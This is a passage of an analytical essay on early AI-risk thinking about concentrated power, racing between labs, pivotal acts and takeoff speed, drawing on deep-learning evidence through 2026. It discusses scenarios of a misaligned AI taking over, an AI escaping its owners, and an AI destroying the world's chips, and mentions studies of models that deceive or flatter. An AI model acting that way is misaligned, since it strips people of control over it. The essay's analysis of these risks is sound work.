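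The people who meant well would also keep a good deal of power. Yudkowsky acknowledged that they would have to choose the method for working out humanity's wishes, and that their choice might make a huge difference. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would approve or reject the predicted outcome before the AI went ahead. He also thought any good future was guaranteed to contain something that would horrify people alive today, as much of modern life would have horrified people in 1800. The judge would therefore have to tell a moral advance from a disaster when both looked shocking, and would be deciding for billions of people who had not chosen the judge.

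### Why the builder's intentions seemed not to matter

In the same essay, Yudkowsky explained why he did not spend more time on Dennis. He argued that without a solution to the technical problem, what the designer of a superintelligence wants makes no difference to the outcome. He thought it would be relatively simple to keep an AI's goal stable while it rewrote itself, and harder to choose a good goal. He thought the hardest part was specifying any goal at all without accidentally wiping out humanity. He complained that people preferred to argue about which goal to choose because it was easy and fun, like revolutionaries who sit in cafés writing constitutions for governments they will never form.

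He gave the same answer when people asked what would happen if terrorists wrote an AI. He said al-Qaeda programmers of ordinary ability would end up filling the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an, while well-meaning programmers might fill it with tiny smiley faces. Everyone would be dead in either case. He thought university and company researchers were far more likely to build an AI first, so he would worry about them before he worried about terrorists.

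Yudkowsky had another reason to expect little deliberate abuse. He thought most people foolish enough to give an AI an obviously bad goal would also get the engineering wrong, so the few teams able to control a superintelligence would be unusually thoughtful. This is plausible if each team has to solve the problem for itself, but much less so if one laboratory publishes a reliable method, because a dictator could then hire people to apply it without needing the thoughtfulness it took to discover it. Bostrom also expected governments to seize promising projects if they saw an intelligence explosion coming, so a thoughtful team might not stay in charge of its machine.

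A fast takeoff makes ordinary misuse less likely for a different reason. Large-scale misuse requires an AI that can do great harm but still follows instructions. In a takeoff lasting days, that stage is very short, and few outsiders get access. Suppose that each year, one person in a million with access to such a system would use it to attempt mass murder. If a hundred million people had access for a year, about a hundred would try, but if only fifty employees had access for three days, the chance of any attempt would be less than one in two million.

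But if those fifty employees, or their boss, can still control the AI once it is far ahead of everyone else's, they can do whatever they like. So a short takeoff reduces the danger from criminals and terrorists but increases the danger from whoever owns the winning system. The founding authors could treat both dangers as minor only because they doubted that anyone would be in control by then.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom took human malice in general seriously. Fear of what people would do with nanotechnology was a large part of why they wanted superintelligence to arrive first.

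### Racing to the precipice

The founding authors wrote about rivalry between AI projects mainly because rivalry makes accidents more likely. The clearest example is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short mathematical paper from FHI that models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI.

The model gives each of the *n* teams a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

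A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to the team than losing, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

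*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this exceeds 1, every team takes full precautions. With two teams that are bitter enemies (*e* = 1) and a *μ* of 1, each team takes half of the possible precautions and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the risk is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own skill, and when every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* is 1:

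| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when nobody knows any team's skill. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to stay in contention, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. But in the two rows with less enmity, the race is safer when all teams know every team's skill than when each knows only its own. The race is also safer when there is less enmity between teams, when winning depends much more on skill than on taking risks, and, in most cases, when there are fewer teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims and merge their projects.

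This is useful advice for preventing accidents, but only accidents count as disasters in the model. In the example of five bitter enemies who know nothing about anyone's skill, there is a 20% chance that one of them builds an AI that works. Each team has only a 4% chance of succeeding itself, and it considers the 16% chance that another team succeeds no better than a disaster. The teams may be wrong about one another, but if each really would use its AI to crush everyone else, a working AI would also be a catastrophe for most people, and it would still count as a success in the model. Merging all the teams would end the race but leave one organisation without a competitor, and the model has no term for that drawback.

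### Which assumption pushes abuse aside

Nobody knows how likely people are to control a superintelligence, or to abuse it if they do, but we can use made-up numbers to see how much each assumption matters. Suppose that one AI is certain to gain a decisive lead, and that if people can control it, there is a 50% chance they will abuse it.

| Chance that people control the AI | Misaligned AI takes over | People abuse a controlled AI | People use a controlled AI well |
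|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 70% | 30% | 35% | 35% |
| 90% | 10% | 45% | 45% |

If control succeeds only 5% of the time, misalignment is 38 times as likely as abuse, and it makes sense to spend almost all one's effort on alignment. If control succeeds more than two-thirds of the time, say 70%, abuse is more likely than misalignment.

One AI gets a decisive lead in every row of the table, so the belief in a singleton cannot by itself explain why concentrated power came second. Pessimism about alignment made it a lower priority. Someone who expects a single AI to win and is fairly optimistic about controlling it should worry about its owners more than almost anything else.

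The chance of controlling AI also affects whether preventing misuse is worth the effort. Suppose better laws and company rules could halve the rate of abuse, from 50% to 25%. If the chance of control is 5%, these measures raise the chance of a good outcome from 2.5% to 3.75%, which hardly seems worth the effort. If the chance of control is 70%, the same measures raise the chance of a good outcome from 35% to 52.5%.

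Raising the chance of controlling a superintelligence from 5% to 70% makes both a good outcome and abuse fourteen times as likely. The Singularity Institute existed to find a way to control one, so it had a special reason to prepare for what people would do if it succeeded. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* described what the Institute itself planned to do in that case, but the Institute had much less to offer if somebody else used its solution.

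### A small group with world-altering power

Some critics thought the Institute's plan was itself a dangerous concentration of power. Wei Dai, who had argued against the plan since 2004, made this one of his complaints in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. He thought this objection would have applied even if the technical side of alignment had turned out to be easy.

When readers defended the plan, Dai asked what process would have governed such an AI, and whether anyone had ever written one down. He thought a rushed, secret project could not have had a good one. He compared this to cryptography, where experts have published security proofs, other experts have checked them, and people have still found years later that the proofs rested on a false assumption. A small team working in secret would get far less scrutiny on a much harder problem.

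One defender answered that even a big, democratic international project would put key staff in a position to seize world-altering power. Another agreed that extreme concentration of power was a very serious concern. But he said he would probably want a team to go ahead if it had a real solution, had checked it several times, and had worked out the governance sanely and morally.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to how Dai described the plan. Dai's earlier draft said that MIRI wanted to build an AI to "take over the world". He changed this to "world-altering" after talking to Habryka and another reader. Habryka saw an enormous gulf between trying to take over the world and advising whoever was going to build a very powerful AI anyway, ideally someone with as much legitimacy as possible, on how to use it well. Others in the discussion thought that MIRI had meant to build the AI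 itself in its early years.

The defenders are right that no project could avoid the problem altogether, but some could limit it more than others. An international project could publish its rules, replace its director and require several governments to approve each important step, whereas outsiders could do nothing to restrain a team they didn't know about. The best point in the Institute's favor is that Yudkowsky intended to act on behalf of all humanity. But outsiders would have had to take his word for it, and the people making the promise could have changed their minds once the AI worked.

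Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who led the open-source project OpenCog, had made a related complaint about both Yudkowsky and Bostrom ten years earlier. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) accused them of "Friendly AI vanguardism", the belief that only a small elite of exceptionally rational people could be trusted to build a safe superintelligence. His evidence included a passage from Bostrom's book suggesting that an international project might have to isolate its scientists physically and monitor all their communication with the outside world. Bostrom added that such a project could in principle have all of humanity as its sponsor and employ a single scientist.

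Goertzel's complaint is partly unfair to Bostrom, who distinguished the people who do the work from the people who decide its purpose. In his example, everyone has a say in the aims, perhaps through the United Nations, even if only one person writes the program. Elsewhere in the book he proposed that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so for the benefit of all humanity. But a say in the aims matters little without some way to enforce them. Goertzel quotes the Ethiopian writer Hruy Tsegaye, who called the arrangement a "highway to tyranny" and said that whoever had the guns and the money would control the chosen few.

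Goertzel preferred to develop AI in the open, partly because he expected this to produce many AIs that would balance one another. He admitted that people with bad aims could copy the code and use it to make killer robots. Open development therefore spreads power but makes misuse easier. He also suggested that an "AGI Nanny" might watch over humanity and hold back dangerous technologies while more advanced AI developed at a measured pace. He granted that this would be a sort of police state, but hoped it would be a compassionate one. Although Goertzel criticized elitism, this proposal would give a guardian great power, so Tsegaye's question applies to it too.

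### The pivotal act

MIRI originally hoped for an AI that would look after the future according to humanity's extrapolated wishes. Around 2016, according to one participant in the discussion of Dai's essay, it began thinking about a more limited AI that would do one large task and leave the rest to people. Such a task was called a "pivotal act", an action big enough to end the immediate danger that somebody would build an unsafe superintelligence.

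The usual example was to destroy all the graphics chips on which people train AI. Another participant recalled suggesting at MIRI that the AI might simply earn billions of dollars, and being told that the task had to be much bigger. Dai thought even destroying the chips would not be enough, since people would start making new ones the next day. To end the danger for long, somebody would have to keep stopping people from making more. Whoever did this would have much of a singleton's power, whether or not they wanted all of it.

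An AI that does one task at a time may well be easier to build safely than one that runs the future, but it is more worrying politically because it would answer to the people giving it orders. The AI in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay would, at least in theory, answer to humanity as a whole. People who could order an AI to destroy the world's chips could probably also order it to do things that most people would object to even more.

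Habryka pointed out that a pivotal act need not be a takeover. An open agreement between governments to ban advanced AI would also be a pivotal act. This is a fair point, since the term describes the size of the effect and leaves open who brings it about. But MIRI's researchers usually expected a pivotal act to require a powerful AI, and they expected whoever had it to be far ahead of everyone else. The few people in charge could then act without anyone else's agreement.

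### Two papers from Oxford in 2018

FHI gave misuse and concentrated power much more attention from about 2017. That February, experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met for a workshop in Oxford. It led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by 26 authors from FHI, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere. Brundage, Avin and colleagues observed that AI safety research had concentrated on unintended harm, and they wrote about deliberate harm instead.

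"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" considered only technology that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years. One of its main examples was spear phishing, in which a criminal writes a personal message to trick a particular victim. This works better than sending everyone the same email, but it takes a lot of effort. AI could let attackers reach many more victims without making the messages less convincing. If each message takes an hour and fools one person in ten, a criminal working forty hours a week catches four people in that week. A program that wrote a million messages of the same quality would catch 100,000.

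Brundage and colleagues also discussed drone attacks and threats to what they called political security. They wrote that governments could use AI to search mass surveillance data, target propaganda at particular groups, and make fake videos. They thought these uses would be most serious in authoritarian states but could also damage public debate in democracies.

They wanted researchers to take more responsibility for how others might use their work. The ideas they thought worth exploring included checking the risks before publishing certain research, and giving people access to a system through a central provider instead of handing out copies. A central provider can refuse to serve a criminal, but everyone else then depends on that provider, so a measure against misuse can concentrate power.

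*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* leaves out dangers that arise when nobody is malicious, such as a race to cut corners on safety, and only briefly discusses AI that surpasses humans at everything. It is about fairly weak AI that many people can use, and does not discuss someone using an obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, all at FHI, did deal with this in the same year. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018) asked how public policy should change if superintelligence were on the way, whatever a person's existing politics. One danger it considered was "concentration", meaning that wealth or influence becomes less equally shared. In the extreme case, one country, organisation or individual would own and control everything.

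Bostrom and colleagues described several ways in which wealth and power might become extremely concentrated. AI that replaced human workers would shift income from wages to the owners of capital, who are already fewer and richer than workers. The first superintelligence, or whoever controlled it, might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Automated police and surveillance might let a regime survive without the support of the public or even most of the elite. They claimed only that extreme concentration was more likely during a transition to superintelligence than in ordinary times, not that any of these outcomes was likely.

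Their case for sharing the benefits was more developed than Bostrom's had been in 2003. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still share the risk, so fairness requires that she also share the reward. Sharing could also become very cheap. They imagined an economy so large that 5% of its output would give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. By their estimate, it would be 50 to 75 times the size of the world economy in 2017, only about six doublings. The important thing in such a world would be to make sure the richest gave something.

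They argued for spreading power as well as money, because most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling nobody's, not even their own. They also questioned whether agreement would still mean much if an AI could persuade almost anyone of almost anything, and suggested that a person's consent might count only if they had their own AI adviser. Such advisers would be a valuable safeguard if a world government were formed through persuasion, as Bostrom had imagined in *Superintelligence*, provided the leading power did not also supply them.

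They still included the singleton among their recommendations, however, under the heading "conditional stabilization". If the world would otherwise destroy itself, for example because someone had invented a cheap doomsday weapon, they wanted some actor to be able to step in, even if that might require setting up a singleton, watching the whole world closely or suppressing dangerous knowledge. They also wanted governments to be able to change constitutions and impose global rules much faster than treaties allow.

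Powers such as surveillance might save everyone in a real emergency, but a would-be dictator would want them too. The kind of surveillance that could catch someone making a doomsday weapon could also let a regime rule without public support. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn hoped to limit the concentration of power while keeping a singleton available as a last resort. They did not say who would decide that the emergency had begun, or how anyone would take the powers back when it was over.

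## What deep learning has shown about the speed of progress

The faster AI improves, the less time anyone would have to argue about emergency powers. The founding authors had to guess at the speed of progress from nuclear reactors, chimpanzees and economic history, but there is now more than a decade of evidence from deep learning. That record is strong evidence against a sudden leap by a small team with a secret idea, but much weaker evidence about what will happen once AI does most of the research on AI.

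### Size instead of a secret

The Singularity Institute expected somebody to find a missing idea, after which a program on modest hardware could improve itself. Deep learning systems have mostly improved by getting bigger. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that their next-word predictions improved along a smooth curve as computing power and data increased. Ten times the computing power cut the measure of prediction error by about 11%. Because the improvement was so regular, a company could estimate how well a model would predict text before paying to train it. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later.

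A program that needs ten times as many chips to improve has to wait until people have made the chips, bought them and found the electricity to run them. Outsiders can watch much of this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, put the largest working AI data centre at 946 megawatts in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (September 2026). In October 2026, it estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months.

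New ideas still contribute to progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a result that costs $100 million this year would cost about $35 million next year. An AI that could speed up such progress would be doing what Yudkowsky wanted from a seed AI, though it would start inside a company that already owned many chips.

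Training a model also takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training can run huge numbers of copies at once. AI Impacts argues that this would not by itself cause a jump in the world's supply of intelligence, because nearly all software can be copied widely once it is built. Millions of people can install a new audio player within days, but each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Mass copying would therefore increase the effect of a jump in quality without causing one.

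### How often technologies jump

Katja Grace and her colleagues tried to find out how common jumps in technological progress are in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). They collected inventions that people thought had caused a jump, chose a measure of progress in each field, and calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new result came. For example, if a measure had been rising by two points a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress at the old rate, so they would count it as a 95-year jump.

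They called a jump large if it was worth at least a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the break to be obvious. Of the 38 trends they examined, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events caused all of these jumps, among them the first transatlantic telegraph and nuclear weapons. Weight for weight, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful over about a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

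Two of the trends came from AI, and neither contained a jump equal to even ten years of progress. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in the ImageNet contest, which a neural network won in 2012. The ImageNet finding is weak evidence because there were only two earlier years to compare 2012 with.

AI Impacts deliberately picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 32% is a loose upper limit for technology in general. It found about one large, robust jump per thousand years of data. In a separate review of the arguments about AI, it called the base rate extremely low and found no convincing reason to expect AI to be an exception.

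The forecaster Nuño Sempere challenged this in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, read about each, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether its progress had jumped. He thought 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the technologies, a high rate for a list whose editors had not been thinking about jumps.

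Sempere guessed that a third of his big jumps would pass the stricter test for large and robust ones, which would leave 4 in 50, or roughly 10%. He thought that test too strict, because it excluded the fall in book prices after Gutenberg. A member of AI Impacts replied that the two projects had eight subjects in common, and that the group's research had found jumps in only three of them. He also pointed out that a field as broad as robotics contains many technologies, so one of them is quite likely to have jumped at some point. Sempere checked his data and found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow fields.

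The two rates are closer than they look when timing is considered. A technology may have centuries to jump, but a sudden takeoff requires the jump to come at a particular stage. Sempere estimated that a technology that jumps at some point has about a 1% chance of doing so in any given year. Combined with his 10% estimate for a technology jumping at all, that gives about a 1% chance per decade. For AI, he guessed 30% for a jump at all and 2% for the yearly chance if one occurs. Together these give a chance of 5% to 6% per decade. He admitted that he had not reached these figures in a principled way, and noted that they might apply only while humans do the research.

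He gave a higher figure partly because GPT-3 might have been a jump. A reader disagreed, arguing that OpenAI had just spent more money to follow a known trend. He also considered a secret project costing $1 trillion at a time when the largest known ones cost about $100 million. Spending on the biggest models was then growing so fast that even such a project would have been less than four years ahead.

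A record can jump suddenly even when the underlying technology improves steadily. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, no faster than a good liner of 1909. Planes then improved steadily in speed and range, but they could not set a record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles. By then they were four times as fast as ships. Someone who had followed both trends could have predicted the jump.

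How fast progress appears also depends on how it is measured. The telegraph of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words. For short messages, this was a huge advance on a ship, which took over a week, but the ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they hold different views of how technology has changed in the past. One example is the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling. He later predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Smooth curves can mislead people as badly as stories about sudden breakthroughs can. But as the record of AI itself gets longer, past technologies matter less as evidence about its future.

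### The predictions of 2021

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff, first in Yudkowsky's written comments on Christiano's 2018 essay and then in a live chat. Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems would come before the decisive one but denied that they would have a proportionate effect. As examples, he said that an almost-working version of Fermi's reactor existed an hour before the working one and produced hardly any power, and that nobody had built a cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

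He also thought there would be little warning in the economy. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time went to getting permission to sell it. Faster design would therefore add little to growth, which he expected to stay near 5% a year until an AI was powerful enough to ignore regulators and kill everyone.

Christiano answered that if some AI could become overwhelmingly powerful in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and would have done so years before. He attributed the leap in computer Go to the work moving from individual programmers to a large laboratory, and argued that nobody could make a similar leap past an industry that had already invested trillions. He expected AI to speed up AI research gradually. At some point people and AI together would make progress twice as fast as people alone, and the next doubling might take six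 months and the one after that three.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. As Astral Codex Ten pointed out, both expected steady progress in the near term, and the world Yudkowsky predicted would look like Christiano's until it ended. But some of their claims can now be checked.

| Prediction | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI reaches trillions of dollars before any takeover | Christiano; Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely | Largely happened |
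| Coding assistants start below $10 million a year and then double yearly | Christiano, tentatively | Income grew much faster |
| Nvidia does worse than other companies exposed to AI | Christiano | Wrong |
| An AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Christiano 8%, Yudkowsky at least 16% | Happened in July 2025 |
| An AI solves the hardest Olympiad problem by then | Christiano 4% | Did not happen |

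The prediction about investment matters most for takeoff. Christiano described companies spending hundreds of billions on automating research, a rush to build chip factories, and soaring prices for whatever they needed. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that five technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centres, equipment, energy and leases. Christiano also thought AI would probably be earning trillions by that stage, but it is not. *Fortune* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. Even so, Christiano's picture of an industry too large for one project to take by surprise has held up well.

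Christiano did worse on the pace. If coding assistants had earned $10 million in 2022 and doubled every year, they would have earned $80 million in 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its tool Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. In the chat, Yudkowsky had toyed with betting on "literally anything else" but Christiano's forecast, and he would have won that bet, although he had not predicted what happened either.

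Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the terms of the best-known bet, on the International Mathematical Olympiad. He wrote that a gold medal for an AI would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depended more on engineering effort and people's choices than on gradual scaling. But he cautioned against reading much into the result. Few people had worked on proving theorems by machine, so there was hardly any trend to break, and neither man had thought about the question for long.

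The programmer Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quoted the company's description of its model's performance. The model worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems and missed the last and hardest. A reader of Christiano's post later reported that Christiano had conceded.

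Christiano wrote before the result, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that public progress in mathematics over four years was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He had thought success would most likely come from a specialised theorem prover in a lucky year with easy problems, but a general language model won gold instead. This is good evidence that AI was improving faster than he had thought. It is weaker evidence of a jump, because another company's system had reached silver-medal standard a year earlier.

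Yudkowsky was also quick to treat a new result as a refutation. In a follow-up conversation with Christiano in November 2021, he said that EfficientZero, a program that had learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames, falsified Christiano's view of modern AI if the reports were true. The program was a large gain in how quickly one kind of game could be learned, but nothing like a takeoff followed.

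### A steady index and sudden abilities

The Epoch Capabilities Index, the broadest measure of recent progress, combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend. A week later, Epoch AI reported that a new OpenAI model had roughly matched that score.

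Five points is a little over four months of progress at the recent rate. By AI Impacts' standard, even a moderate jump requires a gain of at least ten years of progress at once, or about 140 points. If the founding texts had been right about a sudden leap from weak systems to overwhelming ones, that leap would have had to happen somewhere on this curve, and so far it has not.

Progress can still speed up. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the index had risen nearly twice as fast since spring 2024 as before. Grace noticed the same pattern in several of her historical cases, where a new technology's first result mattered less than the faster progress that followed.

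A smooth index can also hide sudden gains in what AI can do. If a job takes a hundred steps, one mistake ruins it, and each new model makes half as many mistakes as the one before, then AI can go from almost always failing at the job to usually succeeding within a few models.

| Model | Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of finishing the job |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 0.003% |
| Second | 5% | 0.6% |
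| Third | 2.5% | 8% |
| Fourth | 1.25% | 28% |
| Fifth | 0.625% | 53% |
| Sixth | 0.3125% | 73% |

The first two models are useless for this job and the sixth usually succeeds, though each model improved on the last by the same factor. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) found that many apparently sudden abilities came from this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. With partial credit, the same models improved smoothly. But all-or-nothing scoring is still the right measure for an employer who needs the whole job done.

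FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, shows how quickly AI can improve. According to the technology outlet QbitAI, the best score on its hardest tier was about 5% when that tier opened in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. At 14 points a year, the general index would have risen by only about 16 points in that time.

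In a 2021 discussion that Astral Codex Ten describes, Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of word prediction. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that no one could tell from a score on that test which abilities would appear when a model reached it. Yudkowsky agreed, and complained that people kept citing smooth trends as reassurance about abilities that had no known relation to those trends. Christiano answered that if Yudkowsky disliked the test, he should propose another measure, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it.

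Christiano's challenge is fair, and the money has so far grown steeply without a break. But Yudkowsky's complaint applies to any danger that depends on passing a threshold. If an AI needs to get a hundred things right to escape its owners, they may learn little about how close it is from the record of its general ability. They would have to test each part of the task separately, much as someone in 1915 could have forecast the Atlantic flight by tracking how far planes could go.

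### When AI does the research

All this evidence comes from a period in which people did most of the research, so a fast takeoff could still be ahead. AI Impacts acknowledges that a feedback loop in which each gain speeds up the next could look much like a jump if it ran fast enough, though it would not strictly be one. It doubts that the loop would run that fast, for much the same reason as Hanson.

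Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has worked with several co-authors to quantify the loop. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson imagine that AI takes over improving AI software while the number of chips stays the same. Better software lets those chips run more or cleverer AI researchers, which then improve the software further. But good ideas also get harder to find, which slows the researchers down.

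The balance between these effects depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, even though the number of researchers keeps growing. *r* is a more precise version of Yudkowsky's *k*, and researchers can try to estimate it from past data.

In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research done per day. If the first doubling takes one month, the next nine go like this:

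| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 53 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. Even with *r* at 0.7, this takes less than five years, so a loop that is slowing down could still change a great deal. Eth and Davidson concluded from past improvements in software that *r* could well be above 1.

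The main objection is that AI researchers need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. A thousand researchers sharing enough computers for ten must wait their turn or run much smaller tests. Davidson replies that better researchers would choose more useful experiments, stop failing ones sooner and learn more from small ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines the question using the spending of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In one version of the analysis, extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips quite easily, but in the other, which assumed that useful experiments must be about as large as the best current models, they could hardly do so at all.

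The chance of a takeoff driven by software alone depends largely on whether results from small experiments hold for large models. If they do not, AI could still speed up progress by designing better chips and building more factories. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat these as two further feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). These loops would run more slowly, because factories take years to build.

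Davidson and Houlden estimated the size of the effect in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They guessed that full automation would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with 8 as the middle value, and they let *r* vary from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years' progress in less than one year at about 20%. Three years of progress at the recent rate is about 42 points on Epoch's index.

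The inputs are mostly judgements, and the wide range for *r* shows how little anyone knows. But the result is more modest than Yudkowsky expected in 2008, and it does not depend on a missing insight. A company could go through a takeoff of this kind in months, with no model far ahead of the one before it.

### How much of the research AI does now

AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but that does not measure how much it speeds up their research. People are poor judges of the speedup. In a trial by the evaluation group METR in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, but the trial is a good reason to be wary of companies' impressions of how much AI speeds them up.

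More direct evidence comes from experiments in which AI does the research itself. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes one in which AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents could measure each failure, so they could try many methods and keep the ones that reduced it.

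AI models are much weaker when nobody can score the answer quickly. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test on newer models in November, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

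This affects the size of the speed-up, because the greatest acceleration in *AI 2027* depends partly on a system that is better at choosing experiments. If that kind of judgement stays poor, people will have to keep choosing the experiments and will become the bottleneck. But safety proposals are unusually hard to judge because experts disagree about them, whereas a company that wants a more capable model can at least check whether its new one scores higher.

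In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects, because they have to change how they work before they can use it. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence, and they see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones.

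They are probably right about hospitals, courts and schools. Yudkowsky made a similar point about vaccines in 2021, but he drew almost the opposite lesson, that slow institutions would keep the public from noticing how powerful AI had become. Both can be true, because an AI laboratory can assign its research to its own models without anyone's permission. Slow institutions protect people less from an AI that can achieve its goals without their consent than from one that has to work through them.

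### What researchers expect

Müller and Bostrom asked researchers about the length of the takeoff in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They told respondents to suppose that human-level machine intelligence existed, and asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty. Katja Grace and her colleagues later put a similar question to people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. These are the median answers:

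| Survey | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all respondents | 10% | 75% |
| Müller and Bostrom, highly cited AI researchers only | 5% | 50% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 10% | 50% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | 10% | 60% |

Respondents' estimates of the chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years barely changed between the first survey and 2022, although deep learning transformed the field in that time. Most respondents in every survey therefore thought a takeoff of days or months unlikely, though they did not dismiss it. Many doubted that superintelligence would follow even within a generation.

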